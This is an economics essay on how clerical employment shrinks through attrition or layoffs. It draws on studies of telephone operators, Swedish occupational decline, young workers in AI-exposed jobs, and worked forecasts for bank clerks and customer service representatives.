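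### How employers cut clerical jobs

Nationally, clerical occupations have declined slowly enough for attrition to cover the losses. The number of stenographers fell by 5 percent a year between 1950 and 1980. The number of typists fell by 4 percent a year between 1984 and 2000, and by 6.1 percent a year in the last five of those years. If these workers left their occupations as often as secretaries do now, employers could have made even the fastest of these cuts through attrition while replacing about four in ten of those who left. But a firm that closed its typing pool still had to move or dismiss its typists, no matter how many typists had left the occupation elsewhere.

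An employer can cut clerical jobs without layoffs by freezing hiring or paying older clerks to retire early. A long period of reduced hiring would leave an older workforce. The Associated Press reports that 34 percent of secretaries are 55 or over, compared with 23 percent of all workers, though this may be partly because some people take up the work in middle age. If all of these older secretaries retired within ten years and employers replaced none of them, the occupation would shrink by about a third without layoffs. Early retirement offers bring some of those departures forward, so fewer jobs can be cut through retirement later.

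Some economists think employers make most of these cuts in recessions. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu, in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, found that American employers had made almost all their cuts to routine jobs, including clerical ones, in and around recessions since the mid-1980s. The jobs did not come back when output recovered. A firm with few orders loses little by reorganizing, and when orders return it may manage with fewer clerks. If cuts are concentrated this way, the yearly averages understate how fast jobs disappear in a recession. If ten years of decline at the secretaries' average rate happened in two years of recession, the number of secretaries would fall by about 12 percent a year, more than attrition could cover.

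Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is modern technology responsible for jobless recoveries?*, tested this idea on 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. They found that output had recovered more slowly after recent recessions, but employment had not. Industries with more routine tasks did not have slower job recoveries either. According to a summary by IZA, a labor research institute, they suggest that the United States was different because American firms may have adopted technology differently, extended unemployment benefits may have slowed the return to work, and weaker unions may have made it easier to replace workers.

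Another objection is that recessions always hit this group hardest. Foote and Ryan, in *Labor Market Polarization Over the Business Cycle*, found that middle-skill jobs had traditionally been more cyclical than others, partly because volatile industries employ many middle-skill workers. That explanation seems to fit factory workers better than clerks, since clerical employment kept growing in 1975 while total employment fell. Recessions also can't fully explain the loss of clerical jobs, because the number of typists fell fastest during the boom of the late 1990s. A forecaster should allow for bursts of layoffs in a recession, but shouldn't assume that clerical jobs are safe at other times.

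### The pace of change by decade

The mix of American jobs changed slowly in the computer era by historical standards. In *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) sorted jobs since 1880 into 20 broad occupational groups. For each decade, they added up how much every group's share of employment had changed, in either direction, and called the total *churn*. For example, sales fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of jobs between 2012 and 2022, adding 1.7 points to churn, and business occupations rose from 4.4 to 5.8 percent, adding 1.4.

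Churn was highest between 1940 and 1970, when people were leaving farms and railroads and clerical work was growing rapidly. It was lowest between 1990 and 2017, when personal computers and the internet reached most offices. The decline in office jobs has sped up since 2017, but its pace is not unusual.

| Occupational group | Period | Fall in share of jobs per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | 1880–1980 | 20–25% |
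| Blue-collar production | Since 1970 | 20% |
| Office and administrative support | 2002–12 | 12% |
| Office and administrative support | 2012–22 | 22% |
| Retail sales | 2013–23 | 25% |

Even a 25 percent fall in jobs over a decade is less than 3 percent a year. Farming shrank slowly enough for a century that retirements and farmers' children choosing other work could have accounted for most of the decline, although many families still had to move to the cities.

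Churn misses changes within a broad occupational group. If offices replaced every typist with a receptionist, churn would be zero, so it understates how much computers affected clerical workers. It also measures shares of employment rather than numbers of jobs.

Deming and colleagues expect AI's effects to take decades too, though they found signs that change sped up after the pandemic. Their evidence for a slow pace comes from technologies such as steam and electricity, which firms had to install machine by machine. Office AI mostly runs on equipment that firms already own, so those technologies are a weaker guide to how quickly its effects will appear.

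### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

If employers are using attrition to adjust to AI, people looking for their first jobs should be affected first. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this in records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Their data covered between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at the same firms each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could affect and divided them into five groups.

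Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Total employment in this age range fell by only 2 percent.

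Older workers showed no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment rose by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 6 percent overall. SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, reports the same split by age among customer service representatives, one of the largest clerical occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that both hiring and departures had fallen for all age groups since 2022. Young workers' departures had fallen at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, so the employment gap between those jobs came from hiring. This suggests that the exposed jobs were shrinking through attrition, though other researchers they cite found signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

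Even if hiring falls by a similar amount at every age, the effect shows up first among young workers because their age group turns over quickly. About nine in ten of the people who were 22 to 25 in November 2022 had turned 26 by June 2026, so nearly everyone in the age group by then had entered it since ChatGPT appeared. Most workers in their forties already had jobs, so the effect would take much longer to notice among them. The age pattern is therefore weak evidence that AI replaces only beginners.

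How AI is used in an occupation provides better evidence about the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with the AI model Claude to separate occupations where it mostly does the work from those where it mostly helps a person. Young workers' employment fell by about 10 percent for each standard deviation increase in use that does the work, but had no significant link with use that helps a person. Trends in base pay hardly differed between jobs more and less exposed to AI.

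### Interest rates and other rival causes

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and higher rates discourage hiring. Many firms had also overhired during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations while adjusting for other differences between them. The table gives their results for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms they could follow back to 2018.

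| Adjusted for | Employment in most exposed jobs relative to least exposed (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Accounting for interest rates barely changes the estimate. The most rate-sensitive jobs are in fields such as construction, where AI exposure is low, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. But the measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 that mainly affected industries producing goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected offices. The gap also remains when computer occupations or technology firms are left out.

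Researchers disagree more about how much remote work explains. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of online profiles and job advertisements by Lambert and Schindler, in which remote work accounts for much of the link between AI and employment. In the payroll data, however, the gap also appears in jobs that people can't easily do from home, including clerical jobs such as teller, file clerk, bookkeeping clerk and receptionist.

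Education is the hardest rival explanation to dismiss. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and adjusting for all three factors leaves a gap that is not statistically significant. Graduates may be having a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at work that people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates, so the data can't easily separate these explanations.

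The pandemic had also distorted the comparison. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to other jobs between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic boom, which had ended by late 2022. A return to normal doesn't explain the other 17 points, which took employment in exposed jobs well below its 2018–19 level relative to other jobs.

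The strongest reason for caution is that the gap is much smaller in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, employment in the most exposed jobs fell behind by 13.2 points in the ADP data but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and workers in exposed occupations, and it leaves out new firms because it follows the same ones throughout. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in exposed jobs, but a forecaster should treat 19 percent as near the top of the range for its effect nationally. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

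### Other countries and call centers

According to SIEPR, other researchers have found similar negative effects on the hiring of young people for AI-exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. Comparisons between countries have to allow for employment law. Where dismissing permanent staff is expensive, employers would probably respond to almost any fall in demand for workers by hiring less. A drop in hiring there would be good evidence that demand for workers in exposed jobs had fallen, but it would give little reason to expect employers elsewhere to avoid layoffs.

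A forecaster should also check whether hiring of young people has fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. If it has fallen as much there as in highly exposed jobs, a general slump is the more likely cause. A smaller fall would suggest that AI has added to a slump affecting all young workers.

Call centers should provide a more direct test, since answering routine questions was one of the first tasks companies gave to chatbots. But if AI reduced the number of call center workers by 2 percent a year, most centers could manage the reduction with few layoffs by replacing slightly fewer of the people who left.

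Companies can also move the work abroad. Suppose a company closes a call center with 1,000 staff in Ohio, has AI answer half the calls and hires 500 people in Manila to answer the rest. The world then has 500 fewer call center jobs, but the Philippines has 500 more. Neither the losses in Ohio nor the gains in the Philippines alone would show how many jobs AI had eliminated.

### Signs of a shift to layoffs

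Layoffs were still low in the American economy in mid-2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey* (2026) shows that in July employers laid off or discharged 1.0 percent of workers and another 1.9 percent quit. Layoffs in finance and insurance, which employ many clerks, fell by 22,000 that month. A forecaster needs other measures too, because the survey covers industries rather than occupations. A bank could lay off clerks while hiring engineers, and the total would hardly change.

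| Statistic | If employers rely on attrition | If they turn to layoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in an occupation's jobs | Well below the share who leave (about 10% for secretaries) | Close to that share or above it |
| Departures from exposed jobs in payroll records | Flat or falling | Rising, including among experienced staff |
| Unemployment rate of clerical workers | Little change | Rising faster than the rate for all workers |
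| Reasons people give for being unemployed | More who have never had a job | More who lost a job |
| Layoffs and quits in finance and insurance | Layoffs steady | Layoffs rising while quits fall |

The clerical unemployment rate, which was 4.0 percent in June 2026, can help detect layoffs but is nearly useless for detecting reduced hiring. Government statisticians assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a school-leaver who can't find a first job as a clerk isn't counted in the clerical rate. The rate could therefore stay at 4 percent even if employers stopped hiring beginners.

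Quits may fall before layoffs rise. When people are afraid to leave their jobs, attrition slows, and an employer that planned to shrink through attrition has to wait longer or start dismissing people. Departures in the ADP data have fallen for every age group since 2022. If clerks are also leaving their occupations less often, employers can cut fewer jobs through attrition than the 10.4 percent rate implies, and a smaller cut in clerical jobs would cause layoffs.

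## Tracing where displaced clerical workers went and what they lost

Between 1984 and 2000 the number of American typists fell by 440,000, but that figure doesn't show whether the people who left typing became office managers or never worked again. To find out what they lost, economists need records that follow individuals and a comparison with similar workers whose jobs were not automated. That comparison is hard for computers, which reached offices everywhere at about the same time. It is much easier for the telephone operators of the 1920s and 1930s, because their jobs disappeared in some cities while continuing in others.

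### One city at a time

Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard until mechanical switching let callers connect their own calls by dialing. An exchange needed two or three years of preparation, but the changeover took a few minutes. AT&T, which owned most of the network, expected to need up to 80 percent fewer operators in large cities.

AT&T's regional companies chose their own dates for switching to dial, and larger cities generally went first. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. For those 14 years, Lowell gives some idea of what would have happened in Lawrence without the dial. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) makes this kind of comparison across the country, using dates from AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper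 pages. Its main results cover 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, where the whole city usually switched at once. Of these, 261 had switched by 1940.

Following the operators themselves was harder, because most women changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people build family trees and attach census records to their ancestors, including records under a married name. This let them trace about 27,500 operators from the 1920 or 1930 census to the next one. They matched most of these operators with working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighborhood. A slump in a city's economy would hurt both groups, so the effect of the dial is the extra loss among operators.

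### The operators who lost their jobs

The number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as a city changed over. The table shows how operators who already had the job were doing at the next census, as percentage-point differences from operators in cities that had not changed over.

| Age when working as an operator | Still an operator | Still working at all | Moved to a lower-paid group of occupations, if still working |
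|---|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | −5.0 | −4.1 | +7.4 |
| 21–25 | −7.4 | −2.6 | +12.5 |
| 26 and over | −13.9 | −6.6 | +9.0 |
| All ages | −8.7 | −4.2 | +10.5 |

Older operators fared worst, and about half of those who lost the work had no job at the next census. The effect on younger women's employment was smaller and less certain. Women who were still working were typically in occupations that paid about 5 percent less. Very few found another job in the telephone industry or at a private switchboard. Operators in cities that changed over were more likely to move away, especially if they were over 20.

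Feigenbaum and Gross quote a 1933 Women's Bureau report on 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, the telephone company had rehired 18 and other employers had hired 33, including ten in retail and eight in clerical jobs. The other 27 apparently had no job. Many of those with jobs had been unemployed for a time and were earning less.

The average losses look mild partly because most telephone operators would have left the job anyway. Turnover was as high as 40 percent a year, and only about a quarter of operators in cities without dial service were still operators ten years later. The losses fell mostly on women who would have made a career of operating, one of the few careers open to them.

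### The women who never became operators

Because turnover was high, the dial also affected many women who had never been operators, by removing jobs they could have taken. Suppose an exchange has 100 operators and replaces 40 every year. If the dial eliminates 80 of the jobs, 80 women lose their work, and 32 openings a year also disappear, or 320 over ten years. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that nearly 14 percent of white American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point, though only about 4 percent of young working women were operators at any one time.

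To see what these would-be operators did instead, Feigenbaum and Gross compared successive generations of young women in each city before and after the changeover. The table gives the change in each occupation's share of working women, in percentage points.

| Occupation | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.49 | +0.55 |
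| Restaurant worker | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Beauty parlor worker | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Office machine operator | +0.03 | +0.06 |

Women in their early twenties went into offices and restaurants about equally often. Office pay was similar to an operator's, but restaurants paid less. Teenagers went mainly into restaurants. The average pay of teenagers' occupations fell by 1.9 percent, but teenagers who would otherwise have been operators were only about 1.9 percent of the group. They could account for the whole fall only if they all earned nothing, so chance or some other change must explain part of it.

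Young women were as likely to have a job after the changeover as before it, with an estimated change of 0.03 percentage points and a standard error of 0.43. The dial had removed 0.66 points' worth of operators' jobs, so the estimate is too imprecise to rule out, at the usual confidence level, that none of those jobs were replaced. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no effect on employment in larger cities or among women aged 26 to 35, which makes it more likely that other employers hired these young women.

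### Why other employers hired them

Telephone companies usually raised their rates when they introduced the dial, and the dial saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone, so cheaper or faster calls do not explain the growth in young women's office and restaurant jobs. Young women's share of those jobs stayed the same, so they did not push other workers out. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that pay fell, although their wage data are too limited to rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction.

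Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had never employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that lawyers and doctors had wanted stenographers but could not compete with the telephone company to hire young women. Typing was an old occupation, so a forecaster might not have counted a doctor's first stenographer as new work.

This recovery did not happen everywhere. Women's employment fell after the changeover in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, and the drop was larger where the slump was deeper. Cities with a lot of manufacturing, which mostly employed men, also did worse. New jobs for displaced workers therefore depended on local employers who wanted that kind of worker and had enough customers to pay for one.

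Feigenbaum and Gross's evidence is also limited to young white women, who had more jobs to choose from than other women did. AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940.

### How far the telephone case applies to computers

The telephone case is the cleanest test available because the machine did one task that made up nearly the whole job, and its arrival date in each city is known. Feigenbaum and Gross think the lesson carries over to later technologies, since operators' jobs vanished more abruptly than most jobs at risk today and local economies still adjusted.

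The changeover to dial was abrupt in each city but slow across the country. Dial service covered 32 percent of AT&T's telephones in 1930, 60 percent in 1940, and all of them only in 1978. The telephone industry had more operators in 1930 than in 1920, so a displaced operator could look for the same job elsewhere. The remaining jobs, such as connecting long-distance calls, required experience. Young white American-born women fell from 69 percent of the industry's operators in 1920 to 28 percent in 1940. Beginners have also fared worse than experienced workers in jobs exposed to AI, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the 19 percent gap in young people's employment.

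A larger difference is that offices were growing. About 20 percent of women working outside farming had white-collar jobs in 1900, and nearly 50 percent did by 1950. Would-be operators could become typists because no machine had yet reduced the need for typists. Computers later took over work in those offices.

### Leaving routine jobs

The best evidence on individuals in the computer era covers routine jobs in general, including factory work as well as clerical work. Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues (2014), in *The who and how of disappearing routine jobs*, examined how often Americans moved into and out of these jobs. Routine jobs disappeared mainly because fewer people entered them, while the rate at which people left did not rise. Routine office workers, often educated women, tended to move to better occupations.

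*The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs* (2014), the longer paper behind this finding, attributes most of the change to people behaving differently from similar people in earlier decades, and relatively little to changes in the makeup of the population. The moves of young people mattered most.

Counts of job moves can show that fewer young women became typists, but not how they would have fared as typists. The telephone study can estimate this for operators because other cities still had the jobs. Economists would need a country whose offices went without computers to make the same comparison, so the effect of computers on people who never got a clerical job is much less certain than the effect on those who had one.

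Staying in a shrinking occupation could be costly too. *The Individual-Level Patterns Underlying the Decline of Routine Jobs* (Cortes 2019) reports that men who stayed in routine jobs had much slower long-run wage growth than men who left, including those who moved into lower-skilled manual jobs. However, the men who chose to leave may have had better prospects anyway, and the result doesn't directly apply to secretaries, most of whom were women.

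### Careers in shrinking occupations

Swedish records allow a more complete accounting. Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, followed 877,000 Swedes from 1985, when they were 25 to 36 years old, until 2013. They used American statistics to identify occupations that had lost at least a quarter of their jobs, and confirmed that employment in the same occupations had fallen behind in Sweden. They then compared people who had started in those occupations with people who had started in others.

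| Outcome by 2013 | Compared with similar workers | Compared with similar workers in similar occupations and industries |
|---|---|---|
| Total earnings since 1985 | −5% | −2% |
| Total time employed | −2% (about 6 months) | −1% (about 2 months) |
| Chance of still being in the 1985 occupation | −11 points | −4.5 points |

A 5 percent loss over 28 years is about 1.4 years' pay, which is substantial but small for people whose occupation had shrunk so much. Edin and colleagues argue that the true loss is probably even smaller, because the comparison workers were likely gaining from the same technology. Most people changed occupation anyway, and only 29 percent of the whole group were still in the same one in 2013.

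The lowest-paid third of workers within each occupation lost much more, 8 to 11 percent of their earnings and more than a year of employment. A simple economic model predicts the opposite. If demand for typing falls and the alternative is working as a cashier, the worst typists should lose least because they could earn nearly as much as cashiers, while the best typists are unlikely to be equally good cashiers. Edin and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of switching occupations. People who earned little in one occupation would often earn little in the next, so they take longer to find an employer who will hire them.

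For this lowest-paid third, time in unemployment and government retraining accounts for only 22 percent of the lost employment. These workers may have spent the rest looking for work without benefits, training privately or out of the labor force. A forecaster who counted only time on unemployment benefits would miss most of the lost employment.

The Swedish figures are an imperfect guide to what happened to clerks. Only about a quarter of the workers in the declining occupations were women, and about three in five worked in manufacturing. Sweden also has strong unions and spends heavily on helping people find work. But Edin and colleagues report similarly modest losses in the United States, though those estimates are less precise, so Swedish institutions probably don't fully explain why the losses were modest.

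The losses were modest mainly because occupations shrank gradually through retirement and reduced hiring, which let many workers change jobs without being laid off. Edin and colleagues warn that losses could be larger if machine learning replaces occupations faster or reaches skilled professions.

### When decline means a layoff

Workers who do lose a job fare worse. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45 percent of the fall in earnings after a job loss to technological change. At that average, if a clerk earning $20 an hour loses her job and ends up earning $16, technology would account for $1.80 of the $4 drop.

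Braxton and Taska measured how quickly employers added computer and software requirements to job advertisements in each occupation between 2007 and 2017. They then matched this to a national survey of people who had lost jobs through no fault of their own. Workers from the occupations that changed fastest lost the most earnings, and these larger losses came from those who switched occupation. For example, a laid-off secretary may find that secretarial jobs now require software she has never used, and so take a lower-paid job that uses the skills she has.

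The survey covers layoffs of every kind, so the 45 percent does not measure how many people lost jobs to machines. A secretary whose employer went bankrupt would have had the same trouble. New hiring requirements can build up for years while she has a job, and they affect her only when she loses it and has to look for another.

Bana compared American workers who lost jobs in the same state and year but in different occupations. Those whose occupations were shrinking locally were out of work significantly longer and earned less once rehired. If AI forces employers to lay workers off instead of relying on attrition, the Swedish figure of 2 to 5 percent would be too low a forecast.

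### Differences by sex, age, education and place

Swedish women in declining occupations lost more employment than men and were less likely to stay in their occupation, but men lost more earnings. Among the lowest-paid third, the gap between men's and women's losses nearly disappeared once Edin and colleagues adjusted the pay rankings for sex, age and county.

Experience did more to protect workers from losing a job than to help them after they lost one. *Training, technological changes, and displacement* examines older Americans whom new technology put out of work in the 1990s. Their employers had trained them in skills specific to the firm and paid them more for those skills. When technology made the skills worthless, the firms no longer wanted to pay those wages, and no other employer would. In Sweden, workers aged 37 to 48 in 1985 lost a little more employment than younger workers, about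 half of it through slightly earlier retirement.

Education affected which routine jobs people stopped entering. According to Cortes, most of the decline in routine employment occurred among men with little education and women with intermediate education. Employers had traditionally hired clerks from among these women.

Swedes in declining occupations were no more likely than others to move to another city, except for the lowest-paid third, who were slightly more likely to. This fits a gradual decline, in which most people could find work nearby.

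### Where clerks could go now

Moving to other jobs worked for would-be telephone operators because dial service could not automate those jobs. The table shows how exposed to AI the occupations are that displaced clerical workers usually entered, though high exposure does not mean that the jobs will disappear. None of the studies above counts how many former typists entered each occupation, so some rows are based on where jobs grew.

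| Destination | Evidence that it took in clerical workers or would-be entrants | Exposure to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Typing and secretarial work | Main office destination of would-be operators, 1920–40 | High |
| Customer service and reception | Receptionists grew 65% in 1988–2000 as typists declined | Very high for customer service; high for reception |
| Professional and managerial work | Routine office workers moved up the ladder | High for much analytical work, lower where the work is in person |
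| Retail | Ten of 33 operators whom other employers rehired in the 1933 survey | Mixed: high for online and telephone sales, lower for handling goods |
| Care and personal services | New low-paid jobs after 1980 for workers without degrees | Low for hands-on work |
| Restaurants | Main destination of teenage would-be operators | Low, because most tasks are physical |

The ratings for office work are the best supported because exposure measures and payroll records lead to the same conclusion. The low ratings are based mostly on the tasks being physical. For example, AI that fills in a massage therapist's records leaves most of the job unchanged.

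Retail is less able to absorb displaced workers than its exposure to AI suggests, because retail sales' share of employment was already falling fast for other reasons. Professional work is the most important uncertainty. Educated clerical workers moved up into it when offices computerized, and demand for it may keep growing while AI does only part of the work. But a secretary who retrains as an analyst moves from one highly exposed occupation to another.

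Care and restaurant work are the safest destinations, but many clerks would earn less there. Some could not do the work, because about a third of secretaries are 55 or over and caring for patients often means lifting them. The teenagers who became waitresses in the 1930s show that when workers move to other occupations, the number of jobs can stay the same while the jobs get worse.

The share of jobs lost also matters. The dial eliminated about 2 percent of young women's jobs, so other jobs had to grow by only about 2 percent to absorb the displaced workers. Office and administrative support is now 11.4 percent of American jobs. If AI eliminated half of those, all other jobs would have to grow by 6 percent to replace them. If only the less exposed half of other jobs could grow, that half would have to grow by 13 percent. If the more exposed half also lost a tenth of its jobs, the less exposed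 half would have to grow by 23 percent.

Employers might create that many jobs over several decades, as they did when farming declined. They probably could not do so within a few years unless wages fell, because customers do not suddenly want a quarter more restaurant meals and home care. Displaced workers could therefore move into other jobs again if AI reaches clerical work well before most other office work, but this would work much less well if AI reached both at once.

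### Who is least able to move

How much workers would suffer from losing a job depends on more than their exposure to AI. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, scored 356 occupations, covering 96 percent of the workforce, on how well their workers could manage a change of job. According to Brookings, the score accounts for workers' savings and age, the number of jobs nearby and how well their skills transfer to other work.

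*Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) finds that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million have high exposure and little capacity to adapt. Most of this second group are in clerical and administrative jobs, and 86 percent are women.

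This is a good guide to who would need help first, but Manning and Aguirre score whole occupations. The Swedish results show that the lowest earners within an occupation lose far more than their colleagues, so some of the 26.5 million are probably worse placed than their occupation's average suggests.

The other qualification is that transferable skills help only if the jobs they suit still need people. A paralegal whose research and writing skills would fit a dozen other office jobs looks adaptable if AI takes over only paralegal work. If AI takes over research and writing everywhere, those skills won't help her change jobs, and she will have little to rely on except her savings. Savings and youth help regardless of what AI can do, so those parts of the score should remain more useful as AI improves.

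### What retraining has achieved

If missing skills cause much of the loss after a layoff, retraining is the obvious remedy, and Braxton and Taska suggest encouraging it during unemployment. But by their estimate, even perfect retraining in the new requirements would recover only about 45 percent of the loss on average, the share that those requirements cause.

Sweden has run large occupational retraining programs, and Edin and colleagues cite an evaluation by Vikström and van den Berg (2017) that found some evidence the programs raised earnings. People who started in declining occupations were 9 to 27 percent more likely to enroll in state-sponsored retraining, but the typical worker spent only about six more days in it over 22 years, and the lowest-paid third about ten. Retraining may have helped those who took it, but there was too little of it to explain why most of these workers coped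 well. Most probably learned their new work on the job.

With AI, it matters more how long a skill stays useful. Suppose a clerk could go straight into another job at $20 an hour, but takes a six-month course that leads to a job at $23. She gives up about $20,800 in wages and then earns $6,240 more a year, so even with free tuition she needs three years and four months in the new job to break even. A typist who learned bookkeeping in 1980 could expect to use it for much longer than that, but a clerk who takes a course in checking AI-written reports in 2026 would lose money if AI can check them reliably by 2029.

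## Putting the estimates together for AI that can do most cognitive work

A forecaster who has an estimate for each step can combine them in one formula:

*Future jobs ÷ present jobs = growth in output × (1 − hours saved)*

The formula expresses growth in output as a multiple, so 25 percent more work counts as 1.25. If word processors cut the typing hours per letter by 40 percent and the insurer sends 25 percent more letters, it needs 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75 of its typists, or 7.5 of the ten. New tasks for the typists reduce the hours saved. The formula assumes that each typist keeps working the same hours.

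To split the loss between attrition and layoffs, the forecaster compares the yearly fall in employment with the share of workers who leave each year. If employment falls to 75 percent of its starting level over three years, the fall is 9.1 percent a year, which attrition could cover at the secretaries' leaving rate of 10.4 percent. The same fall over two years is 13.4 percent a year and would require layoffs.

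### A test on bank clerks

Roessner's forecast for banks is a good test because Hunt and Hunt reproduce its inputs. He expected bank clerks' work to grow by 82 percent between 1980 and 2000, alongside a 59 percent saving in labor. Multiplying 1.82 by 0.41 gives 0.75, so he forecast that the number of clerks would fall from 1.10 million to 824,000.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 897,420 office and administrative support workers in commercial banks in its *2000 National Industry-Specific Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*, only 9 percent more than Roessner forecast. The count includ 326,760 tellers, and he forecast about 290,000. His forecast is much closer to this count than to the total of 555,000 tellers in all industries, because about two-fifths of those tellers evidently worked outside commercial banks.

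But his 1980 figure probably covered more than commercial banks. Clerks made up 64.5 percent of bank employees in 1978, so 1.10 million clerks would mean 1.7 million employees, and commercial banks had only 1.42 million in 2000. Royster (2012), in *Improved measures of commercial banking output and productivity*, reports that employment in commercial banks changed little between 1987 and 2010. Clerks still made up 63.3 percent of it in 2000. The number of clerks in banks therefore probably stayed roughly level, so the test below assumes no change from 1980 to 2000.

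The estimate of hours saved is based on output per hour, which Furlong (2001), in *Productivity in Banking*, found grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1983 to 1999, up from 0.7 percent over the previous ten years. Applying those rates to 1980–2000 gives a 63 percent rise, so a unit of output took 39 percent less time. Royster's revised measure of output adds services such as investment banking and changes the weights on the older ones. It shows output growing by 72 percent between 1987 and 2000, compared with about 38 percent under the original measure.

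| | Roessner's forecast | Outcome, original measure | Outcome, revised measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output, 1980–2000 | 82% | 63% | 96% |
| Hours saved | 59% | 39% | 49% |
| Clerical jobs | −25% | No change (assumed) | No change (assumed) |
| Error from hours saved alone | | −33% | −19% |
| Error from output alone | | +11% | −7% |

On either measure, most of the error came from the forecast of hours saved. Roessner's straight-line forecast of output was much more accurate. The original measure is probably the better guide to clerks' work, since investment banking grew more than twentyfold from 1987 to 2000 while the volume of checking and savings accounts grew by less than half.

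Roessner's estimate was accurate for the first ten years. He expected banks to save 19 percent of clerical hours by 1990, and Furlong's average rates give the same figure. The estimate was wrong for the 1990s, when Roessner expected machines to understand speech and write software. His figures for 1995 to 2000 require output per hour to grow by almost 9 percent a year, but Furlong put the growth after 1995 at 1.7 percent.

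Computers also account for only part of the 39 percent saving. Furlong argues that deregulation started the acceleration. Before the early 1980s, the law limited the interest banks could pay, so they competed by giving away toasters and free services, which took extra staff. Once they could compete on price, they had a reason to cut those staff. A forecaster who attributed the whole saving to computers would overestimate what similar machines could do in an industry whose rules had not changed.

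### Three forecasts for customer service representatives

The table starts from the 2.7 million customer service representatives in 2025 and forecasts their number in 2035 in three cases. Every input is an assumption.

| Assumed input | Office pattern repeats | It repeats faster | Compensating mechanisms fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time AI affects | 70% | 80% | 95% |
| Saving on that time | 60% | 70% | 90% |
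| Representatives whose employers use it | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Growth in inquiries from having more customers | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Further inquiries that reach a person | 10% | 25% | None |
| **Result** | | | |
| Hours saved | 21% | 45% | 77% |
| Jobs in 2035 | 2.58 million | 2.05 million | 0.68 million |
| Change | −4% | −24% | −75% |
| Yearly fall | 0.5% | 2.7% | 12.8% |

In the first case, AI saves labor about as fast as banks did, since a 39 percent saving over 20 years is equivalent to 22 percent over ten. In the second case, the saving doubles. Cheaper service also brings in more inquiries, but not enough to offset the saving. In the third case, AI answers all the extra inquiries and takes on any new tasks, such as checking a sample of its own answers.

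The estimated loss depends most on adoption. If only half of representatives work for employers that use AI, and the other inputs stay as in the second case, the loss falls from 24 percent to 1 percent. With 90 percent adoption, it rises to 32 percent. Using the first and third cases' values for the saving on affected time gives losses of 15 and 42 percent, and using their values for the time affected gives 16 and 36 percent. If no extra inquiries reached a person, the loss would be 39 percent.

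Errors in the estimate of hours saved also matter more as the share of hours saved grows. When AI already saves 21 percent of hours, saving one more percentage point removes 1.3 percent of the remaining jobs. At 77 percent, it removes 4.3 percent of them, and at 95 percent, it removes a fifth.

Assuming that representatives leave as often as secretaries do, employers could make the cuts in the first two cases by attrition. Even if all the cuts in the second case came over five years, employment would fall only 5.4 percent a year. In the third case, attrition would account for about 1.6 million of the two million lost jobs, and layoffs for 380,000. If the leaving rate halved because other office jobs were disappearing too, layoffs would rise to 1.2 million. The leaving rate doesn't affect the number of jobs in 2035, but it matters more to current representatives than any other input does.

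### What a sum over occupations leaves out

A forecaster could repeat this calculation for several hundred occupations and add up the results. The total would be a fair guide if most occupations resembled the first case, because a large economy would remain to employ the people who lost their jobs, but a poor one if most resembled the third.

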